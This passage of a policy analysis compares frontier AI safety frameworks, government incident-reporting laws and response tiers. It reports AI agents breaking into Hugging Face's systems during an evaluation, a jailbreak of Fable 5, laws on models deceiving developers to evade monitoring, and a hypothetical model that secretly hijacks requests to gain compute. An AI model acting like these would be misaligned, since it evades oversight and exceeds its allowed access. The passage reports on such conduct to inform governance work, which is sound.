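| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out such sabotage |
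| Automated research and development | Replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test alignment systematically | Make a strong argument that neither users, insiders nor the models themselves are likely to cause catastrophe |

Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as a doubling of the rate of progress that automation has plausibly done much to cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate would mean making two years of this progress in one, which is an 81-fold increase rather than an 18-fold one. Making researchers twice as productive might not double the rate of progress, because doubling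 the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results.

Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 to clarify that it would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall rate flat. Anthropic intends the threshold as a sign of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The company needs their explicit approval only if a major part of the case for proceeding is that competitors' systems already pose much of the risk. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting.

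### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. GovAI, a research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

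Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments mostly concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
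- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic defends the change by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful one stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections determine how fast the technology advances. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

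This is a serious argument against an unconditional pledge. The new commitments could also encourage competitors to invest in safety, because Anthropic promises to match them if they do. But neither commitment to delay covers the situation the argument describes, a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it hasn't promised to. It also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

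In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays Nathan Calvin's criticisms, which include the loss of these unilateral commitments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by citing sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological requests very aggressively. These are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't fully answer Calvin, because a company can stop making voluntary sacrifices without breaking any rule.

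Measurement problems also pushed Anthropic towards looser rules. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. It asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. By February 2026 this case had become hard to make for the AI research threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

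### Anthropic crosses its research threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its observations of current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in a report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold.

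METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had examined an earlier assessment with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

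It was unclear what the November decision required. The policy's strongest duties, including the conditional commitments to delay, apply to individual models that cross the threshold, but Anthropic had judged the pace of progress across models. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its own plan for this threshold consists of security work, monitoring, testing and reporting, and does not include a pause.

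Reuters reported on 30 November, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the training delay.

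In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development rather than stopping it. He thinks a halt is infeasible, and that it would sacrifice great benefits and risk letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considered Anthropic's 14-day waiting period absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagined six more generations of models once self-improvement takes off. Anthropic's rule would add only 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would add roughly a year to a year and a half. Anthropic calls its version an experiment and may lengthen it, but 14 days is little time to find and fix a problem with a new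 model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published policies in 2025 that used three different kinds of threshold. The companies may have changed the details since.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. A model reached the cyber level if it helped attackers carry out high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. Google DeepMind also used early-warning tests, with an alert threshold meant to be crossed before a model reached a critical level. A model at a critical level needed a safety case, a structured argument that its risks were acceptable, before general release. Internal governance bodies decided whether the case was good enough. The company described its mitigations as recommendations for the whole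 industry and said they would protect society effectively only if other developers provided similar protection.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 started from catastrophic scenarios and rated models by how much they would contribute to them. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, the model was rated Critical and Meta had to stop developing it. If a model provided significant uplift toward a scenario without fully enabling it, it was rated High and Meta would not release it until mitigations had reduced the risk to Moderate. These levels are closer to risk thresholds than to capability thresholds, because they take mitigations into account.

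Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company's models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. This limit measures how well the safeguards work, so a much more capable model with the same refusal rate would also pass, even though each failure could do far more harm.

### The same cyber finding under four policies

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model, given ordinary hacking tools, can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Carlini and colleagues reported a similar finding about Mythos Preview.

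| Developer | Tier | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | Have adequate safeguards during development as well as before deployment |
| Anthropic | None under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing specific to cyber |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Probably the critical capability level for cyber uplift | Get internal approval of a safety case before general release |
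| Meta (2025 version) | High or Critical, depending on the scenarios and mitigations | Withhold the model or stop developing it |

Anthropic's blank entry is surprising because the company withheld a model over its cyber abilities. The policy's changelog records no cyber threshold added or removed since the February rewrite, so it appears that no tier in this policy required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic deals with legal duties in separate documents, and it can act without a threshold. But an outsider reading the policy could not have predicted the decision, and a future chief executive could decide differently without breaching any cyber tier.

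Reaching OpenAI's highest tier doesn't rule out a release either. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model it had rated Critical, and planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of its programme for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI's response resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview, which also went to selected defenders first. Under its 2025 rules, Meta would have had to halt development of a model that remained Critical and keep it in the laboratory.

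### Watching, preparing and intervening

The tiers require developers to watch, prepare or intervene. Watching means gathering evidence, preparing means building safeguards or plans in advance, and intervening means restricting the model's development, use or release.

| Developer | Watching | Preparing | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tests for tracked capabilities and research on other risks | No separate tier | Safeguards before deployment at High, and also during development at Critical |
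| Anthropic | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some more capable models | Security research, logging and better testing at the automated-research threshold | Filters and access controls for chemical and biological risks; delay under some competitive conditions |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | Regular early-warning tests | A response plan at the alert threshold | Approval of a safety case before general release |
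| Meta (2025 version) | Risk assessment, with release allowed at Moderate | No separate tier | No release at High, and a halt to development at Critical |

OpenAI and Meta therefore lack a middle tier. A model just below OpenAI's High level triggers no formal duty to prepare, although good safeguards can take months to build. OpenAI can still choose to start early. On 7 August 2026, it tightened its monitoring of Astra, then an unreleased model, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating. It relied on its own judgement to do this, as it had no named tier for models approaching the threshold.

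Anthropic used to have a clearer middle tier for autonomous capabilities. Under its October 2024 policy, a model that reached a "checkpoint" would prompt further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards, without automatically triggering them. The current policy has no such checkpoint, but Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with less demanding duties. The uncertainty over whether its models crossed the present threshold in July or November is a good reason to do so, because with a lower threshold, preparations would have started while people were still arguing about the higher one.

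All four policies set few deadlines. OpenAI requires safeguards to be ready by a certain stage of development, which gives the company a reason to finish them but sets no time limit for responding to a finding. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. It may keep using the model during that time.

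### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

OpenAI came closer to setting real deadlines after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The next month, OpenAI found evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. It said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. OpenAI promised only to "evolve" the framework, though Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

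The incident showed that safeguards tied mainly to deployment come too late to prevent harm during testing. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered all training and use of models with tools. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

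By November OpenAI had added a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes a rule that frontier training should take place without live internet access. But the April 2025 framework still appears to be the latest published version, so OpenAI does not seem to have revised it to connect these newer requirements to the High and Critical levels.

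One of the August rules has nearly everything a response tier needs. If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule specifies the people responsible, the action and the deadline, and it makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure. But it covers only what a model does during a run, so a test showing that a well-behaved model has acquired a dangerous new ability would not trigger it.

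## The triggers and deadlines governments have set

Governments have set firmer deadlines than developers, but most of these deadlines start only after something has gone wrong. A law can tie a duty to training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model), a capability, an assessed risk or an incident. Compute usually determines which developers a law covers, and an incident determines when they must report urgently.

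| Regime | What triggers the duty | Who must be told | Deadline | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | Two weeks | Apply the rules for models with systemic risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: incidents | A serious incident involving such a model | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code | Demand information, test the model, require changes, restrict or recall it |
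| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Review the report and pass it on |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Review the report, pass it on and write further reporting rules |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours | Review the report and pass it on |
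| All three states: imminent danger | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Use its existing powers |
| All three states: internal use | A large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of a model | The state office or agency named above | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Hold it in confidence; New York may also pass it on |
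| US Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability on a classified test | The federal government, if the developer chooses | None | Examine the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it |
| United Kingdom | No trigger in law | The AI Security Institute, if the developer chooses | None | Test the model and advise |

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but evidence about capabilities can change the classification. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

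Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act gives no number of days for incident reports. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply, does. The time runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
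- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The Code also covers risks that have not yet caused an incident. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, mainly by capability, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They estimate when a model will go beyond the highest tier reached so far, which gives them a reason to prepare early. If they judge a risk unacceptable, they must act, for example by holding back or withdrawing the model. But each signatory writes its own tiers, so two signatories could place the same cyber finding at different levels.

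Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use these powers before an incident occurs, but the Act doesn't specify which finding should lead to which action, or how quickly the Commission must decide.

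### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their definitions, which come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and place extra duties on "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the compute threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws will therefore cover many more models without any new decision about which are dangerous. They could also miss a dangerous model that took less compute to train. The California Legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

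All three laws define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties or the amount of property damage.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
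4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the fourth event can occur before anyone suffers harm, and it depends on the model's behavior. If a model writes devastating exploits because its testers asked it to, it has not deceived anyone, so its developer has no incident to report.

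Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights isn't a critical safety incident if nobody gets hurt, even though the developer can't get the weights back and the thieves can run the model without safeguards. The states' 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. A signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report a serious breach of this kind.

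The states differ more on when the reporting period starts. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident. Illinois allows 72 hours from when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same test or the developer's own determination, according to the final wording quoted in Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a developer's logs give it good reason on 1 March to believe that a loss of control has killed someone, and its investigators confirm this on 20 March, the report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April. The "reasonable belief" test is better because a developer can't postpone the deadline by investigating slowly.

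New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026), the same day as Illinois's. Illinois's law is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the audits don't start until 2028.

### What happens after a report reaches a state

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers submit, and may send them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law sets no deadline for the review and no test for when to forward a report, and it gives the office no power to restrict the model. An analysis by the California State Assembly said the purpose was to make sure that severe or high-risk events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The law provides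 for tracking these events but relies on developers and the agencies that receive the reports to address them. Large developers must publish how they respond to incidents.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap, although it sends each report to two recipients. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, goes slightly further. It lists considerations for forwarding a report, such as severity and continuing danger, and lets the new office write rules requiring more information after an incident. The office still cannot order a developer to restrict a model.

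In its findings, California's legislature says that incident reports help the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's bill copied much of this passage but kept only "monitor effectively", which describes both laws more accurately.

Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are the states' main way to learn about a danger before an incident, but a developer that makes a worrying discovery the day after sending a quarterly summary could wait almost three months to report it. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to one. California and Illinois don't include these summaries among the documents that officials may forward.

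California does include reports from whistleblowers. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no incident has occurred. Officials may then pass the report to the federal government. The law is therefore clearer about what happens to an employee's warning than about what happens to the company's own risk assessment.

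### Making developers keep their own rules

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they define and assess their thresholds, and follow the framework. (In Illinois, this duty starts in 2028.) Tiers used to be voluntary, but under these laws the attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer promises to restrict a model at a certain threshold and then doesn't.

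But the laws set no minimum level for those thresholds. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer complied with the law and how well its internal controls work. They won't have to decide whether its thresholds are sensible, so a developer with a lax framework could pass the audit.

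The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to do so.

### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409, with its classified cyber test and 30-day review, is the closest thing the US has to a capability-based trigger, but it imposes no duty on developers. According to its text in the Federal Register, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. If it is, the developer and the government may choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen critical infrastructure.

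The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, so a developer could learn that its model is above the threshold and release it immediately. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers.

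The classified test and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August. Progress on other parts of the order is easier to track. CISA issued Directive 26-04 eight days after the order. The vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was due by 2 July and launched in mid-July. The White House (2026) promised that Gold Eagle would handle vulnerabilities at a speed and scale "never seen before". In August, Jamison (2026) reported in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that CISA and the Treasury had launched software to screen and organise submissions.

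According to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), Gold Eagle takes in vulnerability reports produced with AI, checks them and removes duplicates. It then discloses the vulnerabilities through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The system is meant to get validated information to software vendors and operators faster. Organisations should still report active cyber incidents through existing channels.

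Gold Eagle does part of the job that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for a coordinator in 2024, but it handles vulnerabilities instead of capabilities. If a new model finds 5,000 bugs, Gold Eagle can help get them fixed. Nobody has to report that a model can now find such bugs, although defenders would need to know this to prepare for more of them.

It's also unclear how much Gold Eagle can handle. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported experts' doubts about its limited scale, voluntary nature, funding and Treasury oversight. The Congressional Research Service had noted that the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse funding in the 2027 budget. Companies have legal worries too. In early September, Wiley Rein warned that the 2015 law protecting those who share cyber threat information was due to expire at the end of the month.

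### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The federal government has also acted on a capability before any reported harm, but outside the system it had just created. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, it told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer.

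Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company said that the directive gave no details and that officials provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If this is right, the jailbreak gave almost no uplift over publicly available tools. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing the finding down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

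Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged that the directive's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs an export licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has done so fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but the article called the breadth of this order unprecedented. It urged the department to explain the threat, the steps that would resolve it and whether other models might face similar restrictions.

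Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Its position is right, even though it was the company affected. The government showed that it could, within hours, remove a model used by hundreds of millions of people. But it had no published threshold, so no other developer could tell which finding would bring the same response.

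### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities in frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models by agreement with developers, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Testing can reveal a dangerous capability well before any harm occurs, and the institute can recommend a response. But it can't make a developer provide access or delay a release.

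### Should duties wait for an incident?

One good reason to base duties on incidents is that a death or a system failure is usually easier to establish than what a model could do in the wrong hands. Anthropic and METR both found it hard to say whether models had crossed the threshold for automated research, even with extensive private data. A legal duty that depends on such a judgement would lead to disputes, and companies might report everything to be safe. The Fable 5 order shows how much disruption a government can cause by acting on a capability without clear rules of evidence. Incidents can also reveal dangers that every test missed, and the California Legislature cited the monitoring of deployed models as a reason for its reporting system.

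The main objection, which Kraprayoon and colleagues raised, is that the report comes too late. A report filed within 72 hours of the first deaths won't let the authorities contain an engineered pathogen. The state laws make this worse by requiring injury or catastrophic harm for three of their four types of incident. Officials will therefore hear about very few incidents and may never hear about near misses, which also weakens the argument about learning from incidents.

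The two kinds of duty can work together. States could start by requiring reports of stolen weights and other serious breaches whether or not anyone is injured, as the EU Code does. They could also require a developer to report within days when a model first crosses a dangerous-capability threshold in the developer's own published framework. Regulators would not have to agree on a common test first, and a mistaken report would do much less damage than a mistaken recall. However, developers might set their thresholds higher to avoid reporting, and a report still achieves little unless the office receiving it has a specific action to take by a deadline.

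## Listing the actions open to each party

The first step in designing response tiers is to list what each party can do. This comes before setting thresholds, even though the disagreements are about thresholds, because a threshold matters only if someone acts differently once a finding crosses it. The list also shows which actions take months to prepare, and so how early the lower tiers must begin.

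### Restricting a model that people already use

Developers have the widest choice. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, sorted the ways to restrict a model after release into five groups:

- User restrictions: block particular people, or admit only those on an approved list.
- Frequency limits: cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- Capability restrictions: filter dangerous outputs, stop customers from retraining the model for their own purposes, or limit how far it can act by itself.
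- Use restrictions: ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- Shutdown: withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve.

Developers can combine these actions. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and customers start building agents that can run without interruption. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later. This does far less damage than a shutdown, but it works only because the company had already listed most of the customers it needed to exempt.

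O'Brien, Ee and Williams also give an example of a threshold with an action attached. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design, the company calls an emergency meeting. It then limits the model to safety-critical users and gives everyone else the previous-generation model until it has fixed the problem. Including the harmless organism is sensible because it lets the company act before anyone has designed a weapon. The example would still need an owner and a deadline to become a response tier.

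These restrictions require continuous logging and monitoring, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out, because a developer can't respond to misuse it doesn't see. They also require control over access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can enforce almost none of these restrictions, so its last real chance to act is before release.

Withdrawing a model also becomes harder as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many users depended on either. O'Brien, Ee and Williams feared that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once it was part of many other products. They recommended arranging fallbacks in advance, such as an older model or human staff, and writing contracts that allow emergency restrictions.

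### Giving access in stages

Before releasing a model, a developer can choose who gets access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. In a paper published by Aspen Digital, Garg, Chernow, Dev and Davis propose public rules for such choices, at least for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The rules would determine who is eligible, what participants must do in return, how access expands, who coordinates it, and who defines misuse and its consequences.

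The paper argues that no developer knows all the technology that critical industries use, so private decisions could leave whole sectors unprotected. Early access can also give one company an advantage over a competitor that the developer left out. All four authors work for Comcast, a communications company that could benefit from broader eligibility. Their argument about coverage is still good, because a developer that picks partners it already knows could easily miss the makers of industrial control systems.

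Staged access gives tier designers several steps between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. Each step needs a condition that must be met before it is taken. For example, a developer might expand access from 50 organisations to 500 once software maintainers have fixed the most serious flaws that the first group found. Without such a condition, the developer may time the expansion to a competitor's launch.

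Vetting users doesn't remove the danger either. In another of O'Brien, Ee and Williams's cases, attackers use a leaked model to get past a second model's filters. The second model's developer considers keeping access open for approved customers, but cuts off everyone because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

### Governments, computing providers and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues also listed responses for the other parties in their 2024 disclosure proposal. A government can warn allies, tighten export controls, or order tests of similar models to see how widespread a capability is. Computing providers can disable a system that is behaving dangerously or refuse to host a model. Firms that synthesise DNA can improve their screening of orders. The table combines these with the developer's actions and adds rough judgements of speed, cost, reversibility and authority.

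| Party | Action | Speed | Cost | Reversible? | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test further | Days to weeks | Low | Yes | Head of testing |
| Developer | Block users or cap use | Minutes to hours | Low to medium | Yes | Duty security manager |
| Developer | Add filters or remove tools | Hours to weeks | Medium, since legitimate work suffers | Yes | Head of safety |
| Developer | Strengthen protection of the weights | Weeks to months | High | Yes, but it can't undo a theft | Head of security |
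| Developer | Delay or stage a release | Immediate | High | Yes, apart from lost time | Chief executive |
| Developer | Withdraw a model | Hours | Very high | Mostly, though customers may leave | Chief executive, or duty manager in an emergency |
| Developer | Pause training | Hours | High | Yes, apart from lost time | Chief executive |
| Government | Verify a finding | Days to weeks | Low | Yes | Developer's consent or a legal right of access |
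| Government | Warn defenders | Hours | Low, but a leak could help attackers | No | Coordinator |
| Government | Convene the parties | Days | Low | Yes | Senior official |
| Government | Restrict a model or order its withdrawal | Hours to months | Very high | Yes, though trust may not recover | Legal power |
| Computing provider | Refuse to host or disable a system | Minutes to days | High for the customer | Usually | Contract or government order |
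| Software maintainer | Issue a patch | Days to weeks | Medium | Usually | Project lead |
| DNA synthesis firm | Hold suspicious orders for review | Hours | Medium | Yes | Head of biosecurity |
| DNA synthesis firm | Develop better screening | Months | High | Yes | Chief executive |

Some fast actions, such as withdrawing a model, are very expensive. Protecting the weights is slow and achieves little if it starts after a theft, so a developer has to begin well before it expects to need the protection. Work on new DNA screening also has to begin well before the screening is needed.

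Most restrictions can be reversed but a theft or an open release cannot, which is a good reason to act on weaker evidence when the action is reversible and causes little disruption. O'Brien, Ee and Williams similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filters, and a high one for shutdown. But even gentle responses do harm if they happen too often, because staff who see many false alarms start to ignore alarms.

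### Who can stop a model, and who can restart it

Some decisions can't wait for the chief executive. O'Brien, Ee and Williams imagine a model that secretly takes over requests meant for other copies of itself to gain computing power. Between 1am and 2am, about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with what users asked. This exceeds a 3% limit on unsatisfactory answers, so the system automatically shuts out all but a few essential users. By 5am the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive and head of information security are asleep, so the team leader follows the company's plan and shuts the model down.

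The automatic limit handles failures too fast for people to respond to, while the team leader can respond to signs that nobody anticipated. A company can also give this authority to more people. Toyota's "Andon cord" lets any worker on a production line trigger a pause, and Amazon has given its customer support agents a similar power over defective products.

Restarting a model should be harder than pausing it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want an extremely high bar for redeploying a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. They cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials, where a company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and made a recommendation for regulators to review. This process can be slow. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. The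 delay is usually worth accepting for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

If a government coordinator has no legal power to restrict a model, it cannot carry out a tier that requires a restriction. The tier should instead require the coordinator to ask the developer to restrict the model, and should name the official to contact if the developer refuses.

### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

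The US Homeland Security Advisory System, which ran from 2002 to 2011, shows what can happen when designers set alert levels before anyone decides what to do at each one. It rated the terrorist threat as low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) or severe (red). *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) reports that the system's designers planned to set the levels first, then give agencies and local officials 12 months to describe what they would do at each one. The agencies and localities had more pressing work and never produced the protocols.

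The directive that created the system also did not define a "high" or "severe" risk. An older federal plan, from January 2001, had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its alert levels.

Federal departments received instructions, and Reese's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2008) lists measures such as limiting buildings to essential staff at orange alert and closing public and government facilities at red. But the Department of Homeland Security gave no such list to states, companies or the public. One orange alert in May 2003 named possible targets from nuclear power plants to petrol stations and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. The department's *Homeland Security Advisory System* page (August 2009) told everyone to prepare an emergency kit and stay vigilant, which would be reasonable advice at any alert level.

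Reese reports that the national level never fell below yellow between March 2002 and January 2008, so the bottom two levels went unused. Shapiro and Cohen cite an August 2004 survey in which 38% of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons.

An official task force reviewed the system in 2009. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), co-chair Fran Townsend reported that it had worked reasonably well for first responders but had communicated poorly with the public. The task force's executive summary, reproduced by Security Debrief, made several recommendations:

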